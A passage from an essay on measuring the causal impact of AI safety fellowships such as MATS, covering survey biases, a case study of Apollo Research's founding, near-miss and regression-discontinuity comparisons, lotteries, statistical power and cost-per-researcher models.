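In 2020, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) selected an even narrower sample. Its staff and advisers invited 242 people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Respondents received $200 for a questionnaire that took two or three hours, and 217 completed it. The high response rate leaves little bias from who replied, but it does not correct the bias from how invitees were chosen.

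The 2020 survey is still useful because it asked about influences in several ways. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when people chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered in their own words. Open Philanthropy warned readers to largely ignore its high ranking, because the survey wasn't anonymous to its staff and some people may have been crediting it for organisations it funded. It also suspected that people who were asked whether an organisation had helped them sometimes answered whether they liked it instead.

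People find it hard to rank their influences even when they have no reason to flatter anyone. For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Kidd listed seven influences on his career in order of importance and put his time as a MATS scholar last, although he now runs MATS. He put a MATS reading group fifth, and valued it for leading him to his research as a MATS scholar, which "kicked off" his career. When one influence leads to the next, removing either might have changed the outcome, so a funder can learn little from a ranking about which of them to pay for.

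### Would Apollo Research exist without MATS?

A single exceptional result can account for much of a programme's value, and a survey average cannot show whether the programme caused it. Hobbhahn, for example, told Bergal that Apollo Research "definitely" wouldn't exist without MATS, though on MATS's page *Marius Hobbhahn* he says only "almost certainly". He explains there that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them see one another's work without committing to anything.

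Evaluators can study a single case with contribution analysis or process tracing. In contribution analysis, which Mayne sets out in *Contribution Analysis* (2008), they write down the theory of change, check that the activities took place and the expected steps followed, and assess what else could have produced the result. They then look for more evidence where the account is weakest and revise it. In process tracing, which comes from political science, they list rival explanations and work out what evidence each would have left. Evidence is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the others.

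Before he joined MATS, Hobbhahn had a $30,103 grant, awarded in July 2022, to do safety research alongside his PhD. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the founding of Apollo among that grant's outcomes. His MATS cohort that winter had 58 people and spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with some starter funding and a starting team of eight, many of whom, it said, had worked together before. The larger start-up grant, of about $1.5 million, came in June, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*.

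| Explanation | What it predicts | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| MATS brought the founders together | Most of them first met or worked together there, and plans for Apollo date from the programme or later | Hobbhahn says he found starting members at MATS; the launch announcement does not say where the team had worked together |
| Hobbhahn would have founded something anyway | Notes or messages about an organisation from before MATS | He already had funding and a research record, but says he developed his agenda at MATS |
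| Living in Berkeley was enough | The decisive advice came from people he could have met on an ordinary visit | He credits people in the area, including his MATS mentor |
| Money was the constraint | The founders committed once they had funding, and similar teams without it gave up | Starter funding came before the launch, and the large grant after it |
| The idea's time had come | Other teams began similar work without MATS | The Alignment Research Center was already running evaluations, though with less focus on deception |

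The June grant came too late to be the reason Apollo launched, though it may have helped Apollo survive. The starter funding and MATS both remain possible causes of the launch. Hobbhahn's explanation fits the fact that many of the team had worked together before, but this is only weak support because they could have done so outside MATS.

His testimony should carry some weight because he knows more about the founding than any outsider, but a grateful founder might say much the same about a programme that had merely helped. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that MATS was necessary or merely helpful. If founders are twice as likely to make such a statement when the programme was necessary, the statement raises the probability that MATS was necessary from 50 to 67 per cent. Dated messages showing that most of the team first met at MATS might be four times as likely if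 it was necessary, which would raise the probability further, to 89 per cent. These ratios are invented, but they illustrate why an investigator may learn more from an hour spent on old emails than from another testimonial.

Hobbhahn's advice to founders partly supports his account of how MATS helped. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he recommends that two to five people work together for about six months before committing, and calls MATS a great environment for doing so. But he also recommends Lightcone and a London safety hub for the same purpose, and says that many people would quickly join a new organisation if somebody else took charge. If he is right, he might have found a different team elsewhere without MATS, perhaps some months later.

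On this evidence, MATS very probably contributed to Apollo, most likely by bringing people together and giving Hobbhahn time to develop a plan. It is much less certain that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and the answer also depends on what "without MATS" means. If Hobbhahn alone had missed the programme, the people he met there would still have been in Berkeley, but if MATS had never existed, they might have been scattered across several countries.

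The last question should be what the field would have lacked without Apollo. Even if Apollo exists because of MATS, it could have added only a few months of progress if another group would soon have done similar work on deceptive AI systems.

### Better questions

Smith and colleagues propose asking participants for the percentage chance that they would be employed today if they had not taken part. Evaluators can then compare the average answer with the share who have jobs. If 60 per cent of a fellowship's alumni work in AI safety and their average answer is 45 per cent, they believe, on average, that the fellowship raised the rate by 15 percentage points. Evaluators can instead ask participants to imagine 100 similar applicants whose programme was cancelled at the last minute, and to say how many would have jobs now. Participants may find this easier to answer honestly because they don't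 have to imagine their own failure.

Adapted to a fellowship, the questions might be:

| Usual question | Better question | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fellowship help your career? | If we had cancelled the fellowship a week before it began, what is the percentage chance that you would have a paid AI safety job today? | It names the alternative, the outcome and the date |
| Would you have got this job without us? | In what month would you probably have started a similar job? | It separates acceleration from conversion |
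| Would this paper have happened without MATS? | What is the percentage chance that you would by now have published this paper, or something equally useful? | It avoids "possibly" and allows for a substitute |
| Which of these programmes influenced you? | What most influenced your choice of career? (Show the list only afterwards.) | It reduces prompting |
| Why did you need this fellowship? | What other offers did you have when you accepted, and what would you have done next? | It asks for facts that someone can check |

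Someone outside the programme should send the survey, and alumni should know that their mentors won't see the answers. Organisers should report the spread of answers as well as the average, because an average of 50 per cent could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were certain they needed the programme and half were certain they didn't.

McKenzie's winners answered questions much like these and still overestimated the prize's effect, so better wording won't make the answers reliable. Organisers can partly check them by asking every applicant, before admissions decisions, "If we can't offer you a place, what is the percentage chance that you will have a paid AI safety job in eighteen months?" Whoever selects the fellows should not see the answers, or applicants will have a reason to sound as if they have no other options. Eighteen months later, the organisers can compare the rejected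 applicants' forecasts with the share of them who have such jobs. If the forecasts averaged 30 per cent but half of those applicants have jobs, the fellows probably also underestimated their chances of getting one without the programme.

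## Comparing admitted applicants with those who were turned away

Selective fellowships already have the scores and contact details of applicants who nearly got in. Tracking those applicants for the next eighteen months usually gives a better estimate of what fellows would have done without a place than asking the fellows to guess.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants is difficult because organisers had a reason for rejecting them. Four designs address this problem. A near-miss comparison uses rejected applicants who scored almost as well as the fellows. Regression discontinuity also corrects for the remaining difference in scores. A lottery allocates places at random among qualified applicants, and a randomised waiting list gives everyone a place but decides at random who goes first.

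### Near-miss comparison

Organisers list everyone they offered a place and an equal number of the best applicants they turned away. They fix a date and a definition of success, look up everybody on both lists, and subtract the rejected group's success rate from the admitted group's. People who declined an offer should stay on the admitted list. Many decline because they have a better offer, and some rejected applicants have good offers too, so removing such people only from the admitted list would make the programme look worse than it is. Fellows who dropped out should also stay on the list, because removing them would make the programme look better than it is.

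Suppose the fellowship in the worked example made its decisions in February 2027, filled its 40 places with the 40 highest scorers out of 1,200, and treats the next 40 as its near-miss group. In August 2028, 30 of the fellows and 20 of the near-miss applicants are working full time in AI safety:

30 ÷ 40 − 20 ÷ 40 = 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points

The fellowship seems to have added ten people to the field and beaten its target of 20 points. But with so few people, a handful of lucky or unlucky job searches could change the result a good deal. The standard error, which measures this, is

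√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.105

or 10.5 points. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 4 to 46 points, or 2 to 18 people. A funder might happily renew a fellowship that added eighteen people and close one that added two.

The interval also does not account for the selection effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 40 of 1,200 applicants score about 0.57 standard deviations higher, on average, than the next 40. If the correlation between scores and whatever gets people into safety jobs is 0.3, the fellows would have led by about 7 points even if the fellowship had never run, and by about 13 if it is 0.5. A fairer estimate of the fellowship's effect is therefore 12 to 18 points, which misses the target.

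The organisers could reduce this bias by comparing only the 20 lowest-scoring fellows with the 20 highest-scoring near-miss applicants. But that would increase the margin of error from about 20 points to about 29.

### Regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity uses applicants further from the threshold without assuming that they are all alike. The evaluator plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to rejected applicants and another to admitted ones, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. The slopes of the lines account for higher scorers tending to do better anyway. If the threshold is 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 should have had similar prospects, so a sudden jump in outcomes between them is probably due to the programme.

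This comparison works only if nobody can adjust a favoured applicant's score to get them over the threshold, nothing else changes at that score, and the lines fitted to the outcomes on each side have roughly the right shape. Evaluators can check the first condition by counting applicants on each side, because an unusually large number just above the threshold suggests that scores were adjusted. They can also check that people on either side had similar backgrounds when they applied.

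#### Dutch research grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder ranked applicants and applied a strict cut-off, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

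| Later result | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next grant up | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Later funding showed no such jump between other neighbouring ranks, where applicants had either all won or all lost, so the gap is hard to attribute to ability.

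The grant did not lead winners to publish more or gain more citations, so there could be a large career gap between fellows and rejected applicants even if a fellowship improved no one's research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in Britain. An early grant increased winners' research income but made no other overall difference to their academic output, though women who won gained in citations and influence.

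Between a third and a half of the Dutch winners' advantage in winning the next grant came from applying for it more often. Bol and colleagues found that narrow losers had mostly stayed in academia and in the country but had stopped competing. The gap therefore includes any discouragement caused by the rejection as well as the benefit of the money. If a funder closed a fellowship, its rejections would no longer discourage anyone, so a comparison with rejected applicants may overstate what the field would lose.

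The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. Across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20 per cent of narrow winners and 18 per cent of narrow losers later won further funding, a difference that could be due to chance.

Evaluators can also bias a comparison by following only the people who persist. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that American scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health later outperformed those who narrowly won one. The near-miss group received $0.29 million less from the institutes over the first five years, but the funding gap disappeared in the next five. Failure may have spurred them on, or the weaker ones may have given up, leaving only the stronger ones to be compared with the winners. A fellowship would introduce this bias if it compared the research of only those fellows and near-miss applicants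 who had found safety jobs.

#### A start-up accelerator in Chile

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied Start-Up Chile, a programme more like a fellowship. It gave founders about $40,000, shared office space and six months with a cohort of around 100 others. It also chose about a fifth of each cohort for a "school" that offered monthly guidance meetings, introductions and publicity.

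The data covered 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. The researchers compared applicants just above and just below the admission threshold and found that the money and office space had no clear effect on fundraising, growth or survival. A simple comparison of participants with rejected applicants had suggested a benefit, because participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise capital afterwards.

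This is weaker evidence against the basic programme than it sounds. Ranking above the threshold raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 points, because a government agency made the final choice and some successful applicants declined. When a threshold changes the odds of admission without settling them, evaluators use a fuzzy regression discontinuity:

effect of taking part = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in participation

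If fundraising rose by 1 point at the threshold, the estimated effect of taking part would be 1 ÷ 0.16, or about 6 points. Dividing by 0.16 also multiplies the random error by about six. The size and even the direction of the estimates depended on the method of calculation, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

The results for the school were more favourable. Staff seldom chose competitors who scored below 3.6 in a pitching competition, and reaching that score raised the chance of a place by about 52 percentage points. Near that threshold, the school raised the chance of securing further capital by 21 percentage points and roughly doubled the number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. But only 59 of the 276 competitors attended the school, and the statistical evidence for some results was weak. Removing one influential firm from the analysis changed the fundraising result from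 borderline significant to not significant. Leatherbee also sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.

AI safety programmes could copy the way the researchers collected their data. Most applicants were missing from standard business databases, so the researchers looked up every firm on Facebook, LinkedIn and a database of investments. They also surveyed all the applicants, but only 9 per cent replied. To test whether missing out on the school discouraged founders, they checked whether those who missed out were more likely to abandon their firms, and found that they were not.

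#### Applying the method to MATS

The method needs a score that largely decides who gets in. At MATS, mentors make the final choice, and the programme's composite score predicts their rankings only moderately. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* notes that the design is limited when funders pass over several competitive proposals for weaker-scoring ones that suit their priorities. MATS's mentors make similar choices among applicants.

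MATS could instead use each mentor's ranking, as long as it records the order before making offers. An evaluator would compare the lowest-ranked applicant each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked one they turned down. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list could also serve as a comparison group, if the evaluator separately counts those who later received an offer.

### A lottery among qualified applicants

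Drawing lots removes the need to model scores. The organisers decide who meets the standard, admit any outstanding candidates directly, and draw lots for the remaining places. They then follow winners and losers in the same way, and analyse each person as part of the group the draw put them in, whatever that person does next. On average the two groups start out alike, including in qualities that application forms don't record, such as determination. The organisers still have to honour the draw and trace losers as diligently as winners.

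Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) illustrate what can go wrong without a comparison group of rejected applicants. They surveyed attendees of EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), before the event and again six months later. For comparison, they surveyed people who had been in touch with the movement but did not attend. They then subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees, a method called difference-in-differences. This works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

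The groups differed considerably from the start. Attendees had about 13 friends in the movement on average, compared with five for the others, and had applied for far more jobs and grants. The only significant difference in how the groups changed was in donations, which fell among people who hadn't attended. This is most likely because the first survey covered the months around the end of the Australian tax year, when many people give, and the second did not.

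None of the other 19 numerical measures showed a significant effect. However, only 78 people completed both surveys, and 42 per cent dropped out between them. One reader calculated that a study of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting differences as small as most of those it observed, and that it would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance. The result is evidence against a large effect on the typical attendee's habits, but we can learn little from it about small effects, or about the few people who may have found a job or a collaborator there.

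Fodor and Tidmarsh recommended that larger conferences take about 60 borderline applicants and admit a random half. This would make the two groups comparable but worsen the shortage of people, since their own study had only 78. The invented fellowship would have the same problem if it admitted 20 people directly and drew lots among 40 others for the last 20 places. With 20 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 44 points or more.

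Mentored fellowships may do better with many small draws. Each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to take as their last fellow, and the organisers would toss a coin to choose between them. If all 100 mentors in a cohort the size of MATS's took part, that would give 100 admitted and 100 rejected applicants to compare. No mentor would have to accept someone they hadn't chosen, and mentors with a clear favourite could opt out.

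### A randomised waiting list

The UK Government tested its Evaluation Academy, which prepares civil servants to teach evaluation to colleagues, without permanently turning away anyone in the trial. Departments nominated 118 eligible people for 63 places. The Evaluation Task Force surveyed all 118 people, then chose at random within each department who would attend in July 2025. The other 55 were due to take the same course in November.

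| Measure | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in teaching evaluation (five-point scale) | +0.84 | 0.60 to 1.08 |
| People they could ask for advice | +8.0 | 2.2 to 14.0 |
| Score on a knowledge test | +3 points | −1 to +7 points |

A satisfaction survey would have shown the gain in confidence, and the organisers could easily have assumed that knowledge had improved as much. Participants already had about two years' experience of evaluation, which may be why they learned little that the test could measure.

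Almost everyone answered the final survey, including seven people who had been given a place in July but never attended. The researchers rightly kept these seven in the July group. If only the 88 per cent who attended benefited, the average gain of eight contacts becomes about nine for each of them. One flaw was that the July group answered the final survey under exam conditions, while the others answered online in their own time. The measures of confidence and contacts were also self-reported.

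For fellowships, the main drawback of a waiting-list comparison is that it ends when the waiting group starts. A programme with three intakes a year could make people wait four months, which is long enough to test research skill but too short for most careers to change. Measuring jobs at eighteen months would require an equally long wait, and most good applicants would find something else. Waiting can also distort the result. Someone with a guaranteed place in the autumn may stop looking for a job in the spring, which makes the first group look more successful than it should.

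A waiting list would work better for an introductory course such as BlueDot Impact's. Participants give up only a few evenings a week, so the organisers could have a random half start three months later and test whether the course changes what people know and which jobs they apply for.

### How many people a comparison needs

By convention, a study can reliably detect an effect if it would find a statistically significant result 80 per cent of the time. When about half of each group succeeds, the smallest such gap, in percentage points, is roughly

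200 ÷ √n

where n is the number of people in each group. Regression discontinuity needs more people because it estimates the gap at the edge of the data, where a small tilt in either line moves the answer. With scores spread evenly on both sides and straight lines, the standard error doubles, so the method needs four times as many people for the same precision.

| People in each group | Smallest gap a simple comparison or lottery reliably detects | The same for regression discontinuity |
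|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 points | 63 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 400 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 600 | 8 points | 16 points |

The invented fellowship found a significant gap of 25 points with only 40 people in each group, which takes some luck. If its true effect were exactly the 20 points in its goal, fewer than half of cohorts this size would produce a significant result, and those would need a gap of at least 21 or 22 points. Programmes that publish only significant results from small cohorts will therefore exaggerate their effects, even if every calculation is correct.

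The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically insignificant result as proof of failure. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EAGx conferences, worried that a small study of AI safety programmes would inevitably lead to this conclusion. Another reader replied that failing to find an effect doesn't show there is none, and that weak evidence can still inform a decision. Both are right, and reporting the confidence interval helps by showing which effects the study has ruled out. An interval from −5 to 35 points rules out harm of more than 5 points, but little else.

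The invented fellowship would need fifteen cohorts to reach 600 people in each group. MATS, with about 120 fellows per cohort and three cohorts a year, could admit 600 in under two years, though it might struggle to find 600 rejected applicants who came equally close to the cutoff. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people per cohort and would need decades.

Smaller programmes therefore need to pool their data, and would have to use the same definition of success and the same follow-up date. The evaluator should calculate the gap between fellows and near-miss applicants within each programme and then average the gaps, because comparing the two groups across all programmes at once would mix up differences between programmes with the effect of admission. The evaluator also has to account for people who applied to several programmes, since someone whom MATS narrowly rejected may be a fellow at ERA.

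A pooled result would show whether fellowships like these tend to help. It wouldn't identify the best one, which a funder choosing between them needs to know. But one estimate based on 600 fellows would be more useful than fifteen that could each be off by 20 points.

### When rejected applicants go elsewhere

Applicants who are turned away rarely do nothing. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* reports that people who fail to win an American postdoctoral fellowship usually take a post on a supervisor's grant, join a training scheme, apply to a foundation or try again, though some leave research.

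Applicants rejected from one AI safety programme have plenty of similar alternatives. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of its roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Among the alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. These alumni all got into at least one of the larger fellowships, so their moves show that people move between programmes but not how often rejected applicants find another place.

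Evaluators call this contamination, because some of the comparison group receive much the same help as the fellows. Suppose 12 of the invented fellowship's 40 near-miss applicants did another fellowship that was just as good. Setting the selection effect aside, the observed gap of 25 points then captures only 70 per cent of the effect of doing a fellowship:

25 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 36 points

Someone deciding whether to renew this fellowship should use 25, since many of its applicants would find a substitute, while someone deciding whether to fund fellowships at all should use 36. The second figure is less certain because it depends on how good the substitutes were, and a rejected applicant who takes a place elsewhere may keep somebody else out.

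The 12 are probably among the strongest near-miss applicants, since another selective programme accepted them. Removing them from the comparison would make the fellowship look better than it is. The evaluator should keep everyone in their original group, record what else they did, and report how many found another programme.

One reader of the audit suggested using substitution between programmes by randomly assigning applicants to one or another. If 200 people would be happy with either of two fellowships, a draw could send half to each. Everyone would get a place, and the funder would learn which fellowship helped more, though not whether either was better than no fellowship.

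None of these designs accounts for displacement, which can distort the comparison in a small field. Suppose 50 of the 80 people in the invented example would have found safety jobs anyway, 25 in each group. If the fellowship helped five fellows get jobs that would otherwise have gone to five near-miss applicants, 30 fellows and 20 near-miss applicants would have safety jobs. This matches the observed result, but the fellowship would have added nobody to the field.

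### The 2026 debate over randomising

The audit led to a long argument about whether MATS should randomise admissions. One reader, who thought AI safety had lower standards of evidence than global health, proposed that for one round MATS choose among its best applicants by lottery. He thought this would show whether MATS helps and how. For example, MATS might get people more jobs without getting them better ones, or keep some of them out of capabilities work.

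Kidd didn't think the results would be worth much. His median estimate is that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts. He also said that MATS can't make mentors accept someone they don't want, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The reader thought measuring faster career progress might take three to five years.

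These objections to randomising a whole cohort are reasonable, but they don't apply to studying past applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to prefer such a study, since it wouldn't make any cohort worse or give any mentor an unwanted fellow. It would also avoid most of the wait, because eighteen months have already passed for cohorts admitted up to the spring of 2025. An evaluator could record how long each person took to find their first safety job, which would test directly whether MATS speeds people up. In the earlier alumni survey, 10 per cent said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Near-miss applicants' publication dates would help show whether those alumni were right.

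Such a study costs little compared with the programmes. The EAGx study cost about A$10,000 in total, including around 100 hours of work. Kidd may also underestimate the benefits, because finding that a fellowship adds very little could free mentors' time, which he regards as the scarcest resource.

Readers disagreed about whether a lottery is fair. One called it a bit savage at a critical point in someone's career, and another disliked that the best applicant might lose. A third answered that if a programme has twice as many good applicants as places, the order among them is mostly noise, so the existing process is already partly a lottery. Organisers could explain this in advance and give those who lost the draw a certificate saying they had qualified. The argument is convincing for applicants whom reviewers can't tell apart, but much less so for someone every reviewer placed first. Organisers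 can exempt such people from the draw.

A reviewer for ML4Good questioned whether admission thresholds are as arbitrary as Thomas-Walters had suggested. Some programmes set a fixed standard and let it determine the size of the cohort. If 15 out of 100 applicants meet the standard, they take 15, though they might have taken 25 if more had qualified. These programmes can't use a lottery unless the organisers are willing to leave places empty. They could still use regression discontinuity, which needs only that people just above and just below the standard are similar. The reviewer expected the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants to be close, and favoured following up those who had just missed out.

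The same reviewer's more serious objection was that a few participants account for most of a bootcamp's results, so comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth leaves out most of what the programme is for. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without help, so a programme may make its largest difference to people near the threshold. The estimate at the threshold answers practical questions, such as whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but Thomas-Walters agreed that it doesn't settle whether the programme should exist.

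The reply is most persuasive when the outcome is getting a job, and less so for founders. Marius Hobbhahn was already in the field when he joined MATS, and if the programme helped Apollo Research, it did so by giving a strong candidate time and collaborators. Nobody has shown whether the strongest applicants or those near the admission threshold usually gain more. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee thought that firms near the threshold in Chile probably gained the most from the school, because stronger firms could get similar help elsewhere, but this was their interpretation of the figures and they did not test it directly.

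Exceptional results would be hard to measure even with a lottery that included the strongest applicants. Suppose one fellow in 60 goes on to do something outstanding, and the fellowship doubles the chance of it. About ten of 600 fellows would do so, compared with about five of 600 applicants who lost the lottery, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. Evaluators will have to investigate these cases one at a time, as with Apollo, and use comparisons to find out what happens to everyone else.

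### Consent and a fixed plan

Applicants gave programmes their data for admissions decisions, and Thomas-Walters notes that studying their careers is a different purpose. To study past applicants, a programme needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment that its legitimate interests justify the research, a test from European and British data protection law. The analyst should work with coded records instead of names, and the report should not describe individuals.

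Asking for fresh consent is a problem because people may be less willing to help a programme that rejected them. If mainly those who went on to succeed agree, the near-miss group will look too strong. Asking on the application form avoids this, since nobody yet knows who will get in. The wording has to cover research specifically, because agreeing to hear about jobs isn't the same as agreeing to take part in a study. In the discussion of *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, one person said they always ticked the boxes that let other organisations see their data, and had been invited to apply for jobs as a result.

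Organisers should also commit to an analysis before anyone links admission scores to outcomes. The invented fellowship could compare 40 fellows with 40 near-miss applicants or 20 with 20, include or exclude people who joined other programmes, and count or ignore part-time jobs. These three choices alone allow eight analyses, and an organiser who tried them all could publish only the most flattering result without stating anything false.

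The Evaluation Task Force published its plan before the Academy began and followed it. It then repeated the analysis with every reasonable alternative it could identify, and found that the conclusions held. A fellowship looking back at old cohorts is in a weaker position, because its staff already know how many of their alumni have done. It could ask an outsider to write the plan, post it publicly with a date, and only then release the scores. For the invented fellowship, the plan might read:

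> We will compare everyone we offered a place with the same number of the highest-scoring applicants we turned away. The main outcome is a full-time paid job in AI safety eighteen months after our decision. We will keep people in their original group regardless of what they do next, and repeat the comparison using the half of each group that scored closest to the admission cutoff. We will publish the results by December 2028, whatever they are.

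## Putting costs and numbers on the whole chain

A funder who learns that a fellowship raised employment in AI safety by 25 percentage points still has to decide whether that was worth $2 million. The funder can multiply the estimates for each link in the theory of change and divide the cost by the result. The answer depends heavily on how many links the funder includes.

### What one more person costs

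Here are the results of the invented fellowship, which spent $2 million on 40 fellows:

| Whom the funder counts | Sum | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows with full-time safety jobs after eighteen months | 75% of 40 | 30 | $67,000 |
| Those who would not have had one without the fellowship | 25% of 40 | 10 | $200,000 |
| Those whose employers had no equally good candidate | half of 10 | 5 | $400,000 |

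All three costs are correct, but only the last is the cost of adding a person to the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programmes. At the invented fellowship's costs, that would pay for more than 1,000 placements but add only 175 people to the field.

The last row assumes that half the jobs, five of them, would have gone to someone equally good. 80,000 Hours thinks the best candidate is often significantly better than the second-best, because the few people who have what employers want tend to receive several offers. If the runners-up for those five jobs would each have done only 80 per cent as much good, the five fellows together add the equivalent of one more person, and the cost falls to $333,000.

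The comparison with near-miss applicants was also imprecise. Its confidence interval ran from 2 to 18 added people, which puts the cost per added person between $111,000 and $1 million before adjusting for displacement, and between $222,000 and $2 million after.

Correcting for the fellows' higher admission scores lowers the estimate to between five and seven people. The interval then includes zero, so the cost per added person has no upper limit. It is easier to report the inverse, added people per $1 million. The uncorrected estimate is 5, with an interval from 1 to 9. If the true selection effect is 10 points, the estimate is 3, with an interval from about −1 to 7.

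### Which assumptions matter

In a product, an input that could be ten times too high makes the answer ten times too high. The organisers can therefore compare assumptions by dividing the highest plausible value of each by the lowest:

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | $2 million | $2.3 million | 1.2 |
| Share of jobs with no equally good candidate | 25% | 75% | 3 |
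| Added people, before displacement | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Useful years each person adds | 3 | 40 | 13 |

The least favourable values give a cost of $1.5 million per added year of work, and the most favourable give $3,700. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but the table shows where more evidence would help.

The higher cost includes mentors' time, which doesn't appear in any budget if mentors are volunteers. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors how many productive hours they had gained from its research managers and how large a grant would have been worth as much to them. The answers from mentors who gained any time implied a value of about $690 an hour. At that rate, an hour of mentoring a week for each of 40 fellows over 12 weeks would be worth about $330,000. The organisers should include this sum, but a more exact estimate would be of almost no use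 to a funder.

Asking employers about their second choices would cheaply narrow the range in the second row. Narrowing the third row's range requires data on more people. If nine cohorts had the same average gap of 25 points, the interval would shrink to between 7 and 13 added people per cohort. No follow-up can settle the fourth row's value in time, because it depends on how long people will do useful safety research before AI systems take over the work.

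### Adding acceleration

The comparison at eighteen months misses the 20 fellows who would have had safety jobs by then anyway. If the fellowship got them into those jobs six months sooner, it added

20 × 0.5 = 10 person-years

before displacement. If equally good people would have filled half of those posts in the meantime, only five person-years remain.

How much acceleration matters depends on how many useful years the other ten people add. If each adds three, the fellowship produces 30 + 10 = 40 person-years at $50,000 each, or $100,000 after displacement, and a quarter of the benefit comes from acceleration. If each adds 40, acceleration accounts for less than 3 per cent. If the near-miss applicants catch up by 2030, the fellowship only accelerated these ten people too, by up to two years each.

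None of these figures includes salaries. A funder choosing between this fellowship and hiring a researcher directly has to add what employers will pay the graduates, unless the employers would otherwise have spent that money on less useful work.

One reader of Thomas-Walters's audit suggested valuing earlier hiring from the employer's side by adding up the months of work gained, the savings on recruitment and any improvement in the quality of the hire. Thomas-Walters liked the idea of asking employers but was wary of putting a money value on the months early on, because doing so requires many assumptions. Reporting person-years avoids some of those assumptions.

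### The Center for AI Safety's model

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the whole chain dates from July 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models of several programmes for students and professionals, including some of its own. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of the models' inputs as first-pass guesses, and the programmes have changed since. The results are therefore no guide to what to fund now, but the method is still useful.

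It measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work by an average research scientist at the peak of their career, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. Other kinds of work count for more or less:

| Component | What counts as 1 | Examples of other weights |
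|---|---|---|
| s, type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10; engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| a, ability | Average machine-learning researcher | An unusually productive researcher 10 |
| h, hours | 2,000 a year | In proportion |
| r, relevance | Adversarial robustness | Hidden triggers in models ("trojans") 10; irrelevant work 0 |
| p, productivity | Career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
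| d, timing | Research done today | 0.8 for research a year from now |
| k, staying in AI | Certain to stay | The probability of still being there |

The model multiplies these weights at each moment and adds them up over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt

It does this once for a world with the programme and once for a world without it. The benefit is the difference, multiplied by the number of participants.

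In the simplest example, $200,000 pays for ten undergraduates to take part in a programme. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and, if they do, works for 58 years, with no discount for time. The programme moves them from irrelevant research to adversarial robustness. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten together add 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

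The results for real programmes, and for two ways of funding research directly, were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, an undergraduate summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
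| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

#### Where the spread comes from

The social scored about 6,000 times as high as Atlas, mostly because it cost less per participant. The social cost about $15 per participant. Atlas's cost, inferred from the model's first stage, was roughly $80,000 per participant, more than 5,000 times as much. The model's estimate of the benefit per person is similar for both, at a little under half a QARY.

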